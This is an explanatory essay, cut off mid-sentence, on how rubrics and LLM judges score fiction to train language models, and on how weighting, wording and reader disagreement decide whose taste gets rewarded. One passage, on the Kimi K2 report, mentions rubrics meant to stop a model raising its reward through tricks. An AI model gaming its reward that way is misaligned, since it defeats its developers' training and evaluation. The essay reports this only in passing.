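# Whose taste a creative-writing rubric encodes

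## What is a creative-writing rubric, and how does it train a model?

A creative-writing rubric is a list of written criteria for scoring a story or poem, usually weighted by importance. Writing teachers use rubrics to mark coursework, and AI developers now use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A second program scores the model's stories against the rubric, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to write stories like the high-scoring ones. Readers disagree about what good prose is, so any rubric favours some readers' tastes over others'.

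Developers use rubrics because fiction has no answer key. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, or run code against tests, and report 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. That number can serve directly as the reward, the quantity that training pushes a model to increase. No such test exists for a good short story, so developers need a substitute for correctness, and they tried several before rubrics.

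### Substitutes for a correct answer

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used people's choices to train a model to continue short passages from books. The model wrote four continuations of each passage, and a hired labeler picked the best one, which in one version of the task meant the most vividly descriptive. The researchers asked for choices because people had trouble giving consistent marks on an absolute scale. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. But the instruction to pick the most vividly descriptive continuation was itself a rubric with a single criterion, and someone who preferred plain prose would have written a different one. People given the same instruction also sometimes chose differently. On a companion task, where the continuation had to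 be positive in tone, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labelers 38% of the time (guessing gives 25%).

Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so Ziegler and colleagues also built a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which text they would prefer. It gives each text a score, r. The predicted chance that someone picks a given text is e^r for that text divided by the sum of e^r over all the texts being compared. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. With two texts, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the framework for standard reward models. A text that scores one point higher than its rival should be chosen about 73% of the time.

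Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) generalized the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the language model through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They acknowledged that the result matched the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Researchers have since built reward models for fiction. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 100,000 pairs of stories.

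A reward model of this kind returns a number without a reason, and changing what it rewards means collecting new choices. An LLM judge, a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two, is easier to redirect because its instructions are in ordinary English. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), for example, prints the instructions for a judge that compares two stories on their fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance. But Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ask in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, "Whose taste is the judge applying?"

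A rubric breaks the judge's instructions into separate criteria that people can read and argue about. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an early description of using rubrics to train models. It covers medicine and science. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria by physicians, its best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's single overall mark. This is good evidence that rubrics help with questions that have better and worse answers, but only indirect evidence about fiction.

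Companies have adopted the idea anyway. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for the large Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness and creativity. The reports only partly document these practices, so outsiders often know that a rubric exists but not what is in it.

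### The training loop

Most versions of rubric training repeat the same four steps:

1. The writing model produces several different texts for one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used 16. For short fiction, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used 8.
2. An LLM judge scores each text on each criterion.
3. A formula combines the scores into one reward per text.
4. The algorithm compares each text's reward with the average for the group, then adjusts the writing model so that texts above the average become more likely and texts below it less likely.

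The usual formula for step 3 is a weighted average:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σₖ wₖ

Here x is the prompt, y is the text, and k is a criterion in the rubric. The judge's score for the text on criterion k is sₖ(x, y), wₖ is that criterion's weight, and Σₖ means the sum over all criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. As of September 2026, this weighted average was still the baseline that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) set out to improve on.

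In Gunjal and colleagues' version, each criterion scores 1 if met and 0 if missed. They set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. This worked somewhat better, but the effective weights are then hidden inside the judge.

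Developers also have to decide whether every prompt gets the same rubric. Motwani and colleagues use one list of 13 criteria for all their fiction prompts. They introduce the criteria one at a time and have the judge compare stories in pairs. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write a new rubric for each request. The model proposes 15 to 20 possible criteria, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes each level of performance. The writing model receives this rubric before it starts to write.

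The evidence on whether a fixed list or prompt-specific rubrics work better is mixed. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical tests, a generic list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what the particular question called for. On the same kind of medical task, Motwani and colleagues got a slightly larger gain from a fixed list (14.6% against 13.5%), though they had changed other parts of the training too. For fiction, a rubric for each prompt means that a ghost story and a love poem need not meet the same demands. But it also changes who writes the rubrics. One language model wrote them for all 19,000 of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, and its leanings about writing could turn up in any of them.

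### Two stories and two rubrics

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a man clearing out his late mother's house. The writing model produces two stories. One is spare, with short sentences and almost no adjectives. The other is ornate and describes the light on the furniture at length. A judge scores both out of 10 on imagery, economy and plot, and two editors with different tastes supply the weights for the three scores.

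| | Spare story | Ornate story | First editor's weight | Second editor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | 4 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Economy | 9 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Plot | 7 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reward, first editor | 5.9 | 7.4 | | |
| Reward, second editor | 7.4 | 5.9 | | |

Under the first editor's weights, the spare story scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.9, and the ornate one scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.4. (The weights add up to 1, so dividing by their sum changes nothing.) Swapping the weights on imagery and economy reverses the result, even though the stories and the judge's marks stay the same.

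Both stories get a 7 for plot, so plot doesn't affect the gap between their rewards. That gap is five times the difference between the weights on imagery and economy, so the ornate story wins under any rubric that weights imagery even slightly more. Step 4 can then magnify a slight lead. With the first editor's weights, the group average is 6.65, which puts the ornate story 0.75 above it and the spare story 0.75 below. Zhao and colleagues also divide these differences by the spread of rewards in the group. In a group of two, any gap, however small, then produces the same push, so weights of 0.36 and 0.34 would train the writing model towards ornate prose as strongly as 0.5 and 0.2. Real groups are larger and the effect is less stark, but nearly equal weights can still train the model firmly towards one style.

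### Where taste enters

Taste enters this calculation through the choice of criteria, their wording, their weights, the judge that applies them, and the method of combining different readers' views.

The choice of criteria settles a lot before any story is scored. A rubric limited to imagery, economy and plot gives no credit for humour, voice or strangeness. Zhao and colleagues point out that an omitted requirement earns no direct reward and that overlapping criteria change the effective weights. In the example, the two stories tie at 6.67 when the three criteria have equal weight. If "sensory detail" is added as a fourth criterion and the judge scores it the same as imagery, the ornate story leads by 7.25 to 6.0, even though all four criteria have equal weight.

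Wording matters because a word like "economy" can reasonably mean either few words or no wasted words, and on the second reading a long, rich story might deserve an 8. Judges are also sensitive to wording changes that don't change the meaning. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges five phrasings of the same instruction and measured how consistent their verdicts were using Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Repeating an identical instruction gave 0.89. Across the paraphrases, kappa fell to between 0.47 and 0.69 for fairly objective criteria such as correctness, and to between 0.26 and 0.39 for subjective ones such as whether a reply is interesting. Human annotators working from the paraphrases reached 0.80. None of the tasks was fiction, but the qualities fiction rubrics cover are much closer to "interesting"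 than to "correct".

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether model judges preferred an intact story to the same words in random order, and changed one word in the question. When asked which text was "better", all the judges reliably chose the intact story. When asked which was "more creative", every judge that had been through chatbot-style training failed this check, and one preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. These were small models, and a much stronger judge would probably not make such a crude mistake. Still, someone writing a fiction rubric would use the word "creative" without questioning it.

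When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their medical rubrics, the trained model did no worse (38.8% without them, 37.2% with), which seems to suggest that weights matter little. This may not carry over to fiction. A good medical answer can often meet every criterion at once, and weights matter most where criteria conflict, as imagery and economy do in the example. Conflicting criteria are also a problem for the alternative that Yazdani and colleagues propose. They object that a weighted average can give the same total to quite different patterns of strengths, so they estimate a single underlying quality from the whole pattern instead. Their model assumes that a better text is more likely to meet every criterion, which looks wrong for prose that gains imagery by giving up economy.

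The judge assigns the marks. Another judge might give the spare story 7 for imagery, on the view that one exact image is enough, and a carefully written criterion won't necessarily prevent this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers kept the answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time, but the models Gemma and LLaMA did so in only 16.8% and 32.2% of cases, respectively. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from clumsy reversals, but the researchers checked the rubrics by hand and the shortfall is very large. In most cases, something other than the written criterion decided the verdict.

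If the two editors average their weights, imagery and economy each get 0.35 and the stories tie at 6.65, although neither editor considers them equal. If a third editor shares the first one's taste, the average gives the ornate story 6.9 and the spare one 6.4, and every comparison of this kind goes against the editor who prefers spare prose.

In practice, the combining often happens earlier, in the data. For some of their training pairs, Xia and colleagues took two stories from the Chinese site Douban and counted the one with more readers as better. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a story reward model whose developers had several language models vote on each pair and kept only the pairs with high agreement, so the training data excluded pairs that divided the voters. Rubrics can also reproduce earlier judgments. Liu and colleagues have a language model write each rubric by comparing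 preferred answers with rejected ones, and they discard rubrics that fail to reproduce the recorded preferences. The remaining criteria read like general principles of quality, but the method selects them for agreeing with whoever supplied the labels. Shan and Shao warn that biases written into criteria this way can be mistaken for objective standards, and that the choice of how to combine scores can hide whose values dominate.

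## Who decides what today's rubrics reward?

Motwani and colleagues print their fiction rubric in full, so readers can check whose taste is in it. The researchers, who work at Oxford University and Microsoft Research, specified its 13 criteria by hand. During training they add one criterion every 100 steps, in the order below. The last column gives my closest match in an older fiction rubric. Vaezi and Rezaei developed that rubric and creative-writing professors reviewed it, according to *Art or Artifice?* (2023).

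| Criterion | What the judge looks for | Nearest element in the older rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alignment | Every element of the request, used in a meaningful way | |
| Plot coherence | Events that follow from one another | Plot |
| Character depth | Believable goals and inner conflicts | Characterization |
| Narrative tension | Uncertainty or conflict, with something at stake | |
| Show, don't tell | Imagery and action instead of stated feelings | Image |
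| Emotional resonance | Real emotion without sentimentality | |
| Thematic subtlety | Themes that the story leaves unexplained | |
| Pacing and structure | A rhythm that builds to a peak | |
| Atmosphere and sensory detail | Mood and place, conveyed through the senses | Setting; mood and atmosphere |
| Dialogue and relationships | Natural talk that reveals character or tension | Dialogue |
| Opening and ending | A hook, and an ending that feels earned | |
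| Narrative voice and style | A consistent voice and controlled prose | Narrative voice; language and mechanics |
| Originality and unresolved mystery | Fresh ideas, and curiosity that outlasts the story | |

The list resembles a creative-writing syllabus. Motwani and colleagues call its order pedagogical, with relevance and plot first, then technique, then voice and originality. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) says creative-writing teachers often invoke voice, "show, don't tell" and concrete detail, and the list includes all three. It also has counterparts to eight of the nine elements in Vaezi and Rezaei's rubric, all except "story". Most of the criteria without a match are more opinionated, such as the preference for unexplained themes. Other scholars of teaching have taken different approaches. Biggs and Collis, for example, proposed grading creative writing by its structural complexity,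 on a scale from incoherent to metaphoric.

The wording favours some kinds of story over others. A fable that ends by stating its moral loses credit twice, because "show, don't tell" counts against direct statements of morals and "thematic subtlety" counts against moralizing conclusions. Sensory description can earn credit twice, under "show, don't tell" and under atmosphere. Seven of the 13 criteria mention emotion. None mentions humour or brevity, although the one on voice includes clarity and control. The ornate story about the dead mother's house would probably start with an advantage over the other one.

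Each time training adds a criterion, the new one gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally. When originality is added at step 1,200, it counts for 50% and each of the other twelve for about 4%. The teacherly order of the criteria seems to make little difference to the results. Three random orders produced models that beat the untrained one 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the original order. But GPT-5.2 judged those contests, and a win rate doesn't measure whether the different orders led to different styles.

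Gunjal and colleagues recommend that rubrics rest on human experts or "high-quality proxies" for them. They were thinking mainly of fields like medicine, where it is fairly clear who the experts are. They also say that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity, a sensible rule for diagnoses that is little help in judging short stories. Fiction has plenty of experts, but no one licenses them, and a researcher has to decide which kind to consult.

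### A laboratory's own account

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI grades its model's work on tasks such as creative writing. Kimi K2 produces several responses, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs using three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop the model from raising its reward through tricks. The company's data team writes the third set for particular kinds of instruction.

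Part of the taste comes from Moonshot's staff, and part from a general idea of what a good assistant is like. Those two could easily conflict in fiction, since a narrator can be evasive or unpleasant on purpose. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its "internal priors", the leanings it already has. Some of those leanings come from the open-source and in-house preference datasets Moonshot first used to train K2 as a critic, so they reflect the taste of whoever made the choices in that data.

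Moonshot also keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, and the report argues that this grounds the critic's more subjective judgments. This might make the critic more careful in general, but it is hard to see how it would teach the critic to judge whether a metaphor works.

Even the role developers assign to a judge encodes some taste. In Writer-R1, where a model writes a new rubric for each request, Zhao and colleagues tell the judge (in Chinese) to act as "a rigorous academic reviewer". A magazine editor or a commuter passing the time would presumably read the same story differently.

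### What the points do

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines in unusual detail how one rubric allocates points. The texts are Korean argumentative essays, not fiction, but the scoring works the same way. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored six essays by school pupils and 24 by four language models. The undergraduates had also helped write the rubric, which adapts a framework from South Korea's national language institute. The institute's framework gives expression 10 of 45 points, while the adapted rubric gives it 50 of 100, with 40 for content and 10 for organization.

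All three readers gave each of the four models a higher average score than they gave the pupils. Overall, the models averaged 71.8 points and the pupils 53.4. Nearly half of that gap came from two formal criteria, one for correct spelling and usage and one for suitable register. The models received full marks for spelling and usage in all 72 ratings.

The 50 points for expression don't explain the ranking. When Park and Han gave all 16 criteria equal weight, the gap grew from about 18 points to about 21. When they gave equal weight to content, organization and expression, it grew to about 23. The two editors' criteria conflicted, but here 12 of the 16 favoured the models, so the choice of criteria mostly determined the ranking, and reasonable changes to the weights make little difference.

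The pupils came first, or tied for first, on three criteria: creative content, creative expression and natural Korean phrasing. Creative content was worth 10 points. If the other criteria kept their proportions, it would have to be worth about 44 for the pupils to match the models' total score. A teacher could sincerely think creative content deserves that much weight in essays, and many readers would think so for fiction, but it would be a large change to this rubric.

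The three readers also agreed much less about those criteria than about the total. On natural phrasing, one reader placed all four models above the pupils and another placed all four below. The rubric's scales didn't help, since they set percentage thresholds for spelling errors but allowed only a 10 or a 0 for creative content. A designer who kept only the criteria on which readers agree would delete the ones on which the pupils did best.

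The study was small, and the readers wrote the rubric by drawing on an earlier round in which they had learned which essays came from models. They also guessed the source of each essay while scoring it. The exact size of the gap is therefore not very reliable, but the calculation about weights doesn't depend on it much.

### The judge's own preferences

Motwani and colleagues train a small model and use a frozen copy of it as the judge, so the reward depends partly on what that copy classifies as a "genuine emotional response."

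Larger judges don't agree about the results either. On one public benchmark, three of them compared stories from the trained and untrained models. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 59.2%. The judges also scored each story separately, out of 100, against the benchmark's rubric. Training raised the average score GPT-5.2 gave by about 5 points and the average DeepSeek gave by about 7, but lowered the average Claude gave by just under 1.

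There is also evidence that a model judge can favour AI writing over human writing when people don't. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit with 100 by five recent models. With the sources hidden, 115 people and one model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities.

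People rated the two groups much the same. For creativity, the human stories averaged 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily produce. Of the 11 qualities, only elaboration and, more surprisingly, authenticity showed a statistically significant difference, and both favoured AI. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 and gave every AI story full marks on six of them, including creativity and originality. It also gave the human stories a high average for creativity, 4.90, so the gap there is small in points. The gap was larger on novelty, where the human stories averaged 4.20 and the AI stories 4.90.

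The judge's marks also seemed to reflect a different idea of creativity from people's. Its creativity marks were most closely related to its marks for elaboration, while people's were related to their marks for novelty, originality and surprise, among others. On the human-written stories, the judge's marks for surprise were essentially unrelated to people's (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking).

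Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, which was older than the models whose stories it evaluated. Each story received about two human ratings on average, which is few for such a subjective task. The translations worry me more, because 105 of the 115 people were native Italian speakers, and anyone who read a human story in Italian read a translation by Gemini 3 Pro. Translation could have removed some of the differences that people would otherwise have noticed.

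It is also unclear how this bias affects training, where the judge scores only AI stories. If they all get 5 out of 5, every reward equals the group average and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Comparing stories in pairs, as Motwani and colleagues do, avoids this by forcing a choice. But the features that led the judge to favor AI stories could then decide the winner. If elaboration is one of them, the more elaborate story will tend to win, whether or not the rubric mentions elaboration.

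To find out what an AI judge responds to, Moëll read the chain of thought that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, writes before it answers. Moëll gave it 30 texts in six tiers, from the openings of novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf down to 4chan posts. R1 put 24 of the 30 in the tier that Moëll had assigned. The tiers already follow a conventional ranking of literature, so this agreement is evidence that R1 has learned that ranking. In its reasoning, R1 gave more weight to deliberate choices than to correctness. It typically gave clear, accurate news writing 6 out of 10 and most of the literary passages 9 or 10.

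R1 also named the writer or the work in 6 of its 30 chains of thought, all for passages in the top two tiers. In one, it wrote "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately" and reclassified an Orwell essay from journalism to literature. The four literary passages it identified averaged 9.5, while the one it didn't, by James Baldwin, got 8. To test whether fame was raising the scores, Moëll wrote imitations of the five literary authors on new subjects. Over five runs, the imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. But Moëll acknowledges that an imitation of Morrison is likely to be worse than Morrison's own writing, so the effect of fame remains uncertain.

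In another, more informative experiment, Moëll damaged one feature at a time in five famous passages and measured how far R1's score fell. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 for breaking up the sentence structure and 2.3 for making the voice generic. Yet R1 often praised precise word choice in its reasoning. A developer who checks a judge by reading its explanations could therefore be badly misled about what it rewards.

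The losses also varied a lot between authors. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, so how much "voice" matters can depend heavily on the writer. Moëll had no human scores for comparison, and human readers might show the same pattern.

### Professional writers, automated graders and crowds

The obvious remedy is to ask professional writers, as Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* does to rank models on creative, business and everyday writing. Surge sells expert judgment and training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to find that cheaper judges fail.

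According to Surge AI, the judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. They made more than 5,000 comparisons between pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which, and they scored eight qualities, including humour. Surge picked people who already had high scores on its platform for writing and for evaluating writing, so its own idea of good evaluation shaped the panel.

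Surge contrasts these verdicts with those of EQ-Bench, a popular leaderboard on which a version of Claude grades creative writing. Surge reports that the EQ-Bench grader agreed with the expert writers as little as 43% of the time, while guessing between two responses would give 50%. The 43% figure is hard to interpret because "as little as" suggests it is the lowest of several, and Surge doesn't say how often its experts agreed with one another. For a rough comparison, each pair of the three annotators in Motwani and colleagues' study chose the same story 77% to 85% of the time.

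One of Surge's examples is more persuasive than the percentage. The prompt asked for a story in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown about going from high school to college. An expert counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of one response. Several experts unanimously preferred the other response, by Gemini 3 Flash, but the EQ-Bench grader strongly preferred the overwritten one.

EQ-Bench's rubric has two criteria against this fault, which favour writing that avoids flowery verbosity and "poetic overload". The grader picked Gemini's story on both, but it picked the overwritten story on the other seven criteria, including the avoidance of clichés. The grader marks the strength of each preference with plus signs, and the overwritten story received 28 to Gemini's 3, so the other criteria far outweighed the two against purple prose.

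The overwritten story came from Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained to judge its own creative writing. Surge AI says K2 ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time, but it is 33rd of 35 on an August 2026 version of Surge's own leaderboard. This doesn't prove that self-judging caused the style, since much else goes into training a model, and the newer Kimi K3 shares fourth place. But a developer could have judged K2's writing to be among the best or among the worst, depending on which leaderboard it trusted.

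Surge AI's criticism of crowds is less well supported. On LMArena, members of the public compare two responses and vote for one. Surge argues that voters often spend only a few seconds on each comparison, so they reward confident prose and polished formatting and miss contradictions in the plot. That is plausible, but Surge gives no figures. Lay readers may also want different things from a story than professional writers do, in which case some of what Surge treats as carelessness is a difference in taste.

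The experts have their own tastes. Surge named its benchmark after Hemingway and ends its account by praising prose as architecture rather than interior decoration, so the project probably leans towards restraint. But the verdicts don't always favour plain writing. In another of Surge's examples, the judge chose a strange, initially confusing story over a simple one that the judge found boring.

### Which writers companies look for

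A job advert from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives some idea of whose judgments developers want to buy. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers*, the company offered writers in at least a dozen categories $40 to $125 an hour to "evaluate, refine, and create" text for its chatbot Grok.

xAI's *Writing Specialist* advert requires applicants in creative fiction to meet at least two conditions from a list, with proof such as ISBNs or the websites of awards. The A.V. Club's *xAI is hiring the world's most overqualified "AI writing" babysitters* quotes two of the advert's requirements: "verified novel publishing deals" and "at least two produced feature films". Publishers, film studios and prize juries have therefore already selected the people who would judge Grok's prose. All applicants also need flawless grammar and experience with style guides, which suits a copyeditor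 better than a novelist who writes in dialect.

These are very different people from the roughly 40 contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. But an advert shows only whom a company hoped to attract, not who took the job, how many of them wrote fiction, or how much their verdicts counted in training.

There is even less evidence about languages. Odisha Bytes' *Elon Musk's xAI Hiring Writing Specialists To Train Grok AI chatbot* reports that xAI required proven proficiency in English, so a celebrated Bengali novelist could meet its publishing requirement but not its language requirement. The three annotators who evaluated Motwani and colleagues' stories were all native English speakers. The instructions in Writer-R1 show that Chinese developers also use Chinese, but I found no comparable advert for fiction writers in other languages.

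## How far do readers agree about good prose?

Hiring professional writers as judges would largely settle whose taste a rubric should follow, provided those writers agreed with one another and other readers agreed with them. Raw percentages are a poor way to check this, because two people who choose between two stories by tossing coins will agree half the time. Measures of inter-rater agreement subtract this chance agreement, and Fleiss's kappa is the usual one when more than two people judge each item.

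Suppose three readers each choose the better story in ten comparisons. In four of them all three make the same choice, and in the other six they split two to one. Three readers form three pairs. When the readers are unanimous, all three pairs agree, which scores 1. When they split, only one pair agrees, which scores 1/3. The average agreement is

P = (4 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6

If the readers chose the left-hand story half the time overall, the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

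κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

### Sixty readers and 2,000 pairs of passages

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 freelance workers in English-speaking countries to say which of two passages they preferred. Each person filled in a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then judged 100 pairs. Three people judged each set of 100, for a total of 2,000 pairs. The passages were 150 words long, cut at random from old novels, recent Kindle fiction, poems, workshop stories and hobbyists' stories from Reddit. In 600 of the pairs, one passage was by Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1.

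The mean kappa was 0.14. If every reader had picked a side, and picked each side equally often, this kappa would mean unanimous choices on about 36 pairs in 100, compared with 25 from guessing.

Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across the 20 groups of three readers. The standard deviation was 0.10, compared with the roughly 0.06 expected from chance alone for groups of this size, so some groups really did agree more than others. But each group read different passages, so the difference could be due to either the readers or the passages.

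The readers shared some tastes. Majority choices leaned towards suspense, themes of identity and vivid sensory imagery, and away from repetition and fragmented sentences. Only six of the 60 people chose human passages over AI ones more often than the reverse. This agreement is surprisingly broad, though a random excerpt from the middle of a novel is probably at a disadvantage against a passage that a model wrote to stand alone.

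Chung and colleagues then tried to predict the choices. For each reader, they trained a small language model on 90 of the 100 choices and tested it on the other 10, rotating until they had tested every choice. The models were right 75.8% of the time. The same method was right 67.7% of the time when predicting the majority's choices, and the researchers conclude that aggregate preferences are harder to model than personal ones.

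This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested each model after each of ten passes through its training data and kept the best test score, which inflates the result. The inflation is much larger on a test of 10 choices than on the majority model's test of about 200. Ten independent rounds of random guessing would give an average best score of about 74% on 10 choices and about 55% on 200. Ten versions of the same model are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the published results don't show by how much.

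Some of the other methods in the study don't have this problem. Logistic regression, a simple formula fitted once to each reader's choices, was right about 62% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked without examples which text people in general would prefer, predicted the majority's choices about as well as the trained model. On these figures, the majority is easier to predict than the individual, perhaps because a majority vote cancels out some of each reader's slips.

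The survey did little to help predict readers' choices. Readers' answers differed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.06 for favourite genres and 0.18 for the importance of qualities such as rich characters (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Given only a reader's survey answers and demographic details, o4-mini predicted 61.4% of that reader's choices. The most accurate method that used the survey started with the same weights for everyone and adjusted them slightly based on each reader's answers. It was right 62.4% of the time for readers in its training data and 63.4% for new readers, so most of its accuracy probably comes from what readers have in common. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may not have asked the relevant questions, that 60 readers may be too few, or that what people say they like may conflict with what they choose.

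### Two kinds of reader

Even when average agreement is low, readers could still agree within groups. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such groups in five existing datasets with a total of 1,471 stories and ratings from 101 readers. They wanted to explain why some studies find that people prefer AI fiction and others find the opposite.

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of every story by computer, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, the number of different rhetorical devices and how much the mood varies. For each reader, they then trained a separate random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They used how much each feature contributed to the forest's predictions as a profile of the reader, and sorted the profiles into two clusters.

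Most lay readers fell into one cluster, where complex sentences, varied vocabulary and readability mattered most. Most critics and professional writers fell into the other, where the important features included variety of theme, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood. Creative-writing students were spread across both. The match with expertise is more impressive because the clustering used no information about who was an expert.

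On this account, AI fiction does well when its features suit the people judging it, so studies with different readers can produce opposite results, each accurate for its own readers. The share of comparisons in which readers favoured the AI text does vary greatly, as the figures for four of the datasets show.

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | AI favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | Synopses by a small 2019-era model, BART | 58% |
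| 10 creative-writing students | Five comic stories | Stories by 12 models | 23% |
| 6 literary critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | Synopses by GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | Stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

Each group of readers judged different texts, so the differences between groups may come from the texts as well as from taste. The business students might well have preferred *The New Yorker* too. The clusters have the same weakness, because a model can only learn from features that vary in the stories its reader saw. Pron's synopses vary much more in mood than GPT-4's do, so anyone who preferred Pron, for whatever reason, would look like a reader who cares about mood. The creative-writing students read from a single pool of stories and still landed in both clusters, which is some evidence that the texts don't explain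 everything. But each of them read only 13 stories, which is very few for estimating the importance of 17 features.

The importances also don't show whether a reader likes or dislikes a feature. A reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them could have identical profiles, so two people in the same cluster may pay attention to the same things and still disagree about every story. The 17 features also leave out a lot. Among the omissions, Marco and colleagues mention narrative framing, allusions to other works, political outlook and the power to engage or move a reader. None of the features measures whether a joke works, although one dataset consists entirely of comic stories about a man fighting a pterodactyl.

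A fairer test gives lay and expert readers the same texts. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) did this with stories of about five sentences by 60 people and 60 models. The 96 lay readers rated the AI stories as more creative than the human ones, while the two expert raters did not. Lay ratings followed linguistic complexity, such as the number of words, much as in the lay cluster that Marco and colleagues found. Expert ratings were more closely related to complexity of meaning. The experts were two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, so their ratings are weak evidence of what the literary world would think. Still, the study suggests that expertise affects readers' judgments even when the texts are the same.

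### How much experts agree with one another

In the classic study of this question, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers included English teachers, scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and no one tried to align their standards. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

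Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. They found substantial agreement about which papers were better, plus five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. Earlier, Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found a similar core of agreement among 20 readers, but only three weak schools that might have been due to chance. Diederich's 1961 study was much larger, so its schools are more believable, but the common core and the schools together explained less than half the variation in its grades. Readers in each field also agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the teachers' standards were the closest to a shared standard.

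A correlation of 0.31 sounds much better than a kappa of 0.14, but the two numbers measure different things. If grades follow a bell curve, two readers whose grades correlate at r will agree about which of two texts is better with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

(with the arcsine in radians). For r = 0.31 this gives 60%, or a kappa of 0.20. The corresponding figure for the freelance workers in *LiteraryTaste* is 57%, so Diederich's distinguished readers seem to have agreed only slightly more.

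Psychologists who study creativity report much higher agreement. Many use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts independently rate a set of poems, stories or pictures using their own idea of creativity, which is nearly the opposite of scoring with a rubric. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile’s Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges must know the field but need no explicit criteria. A work counts as creative if they agree that it is, even if they can't say why.

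Studies that use it usually report reliabilities above 0.70, and often above 0.90. But these figures describe the average of a whole panel. If single judges correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k judges is

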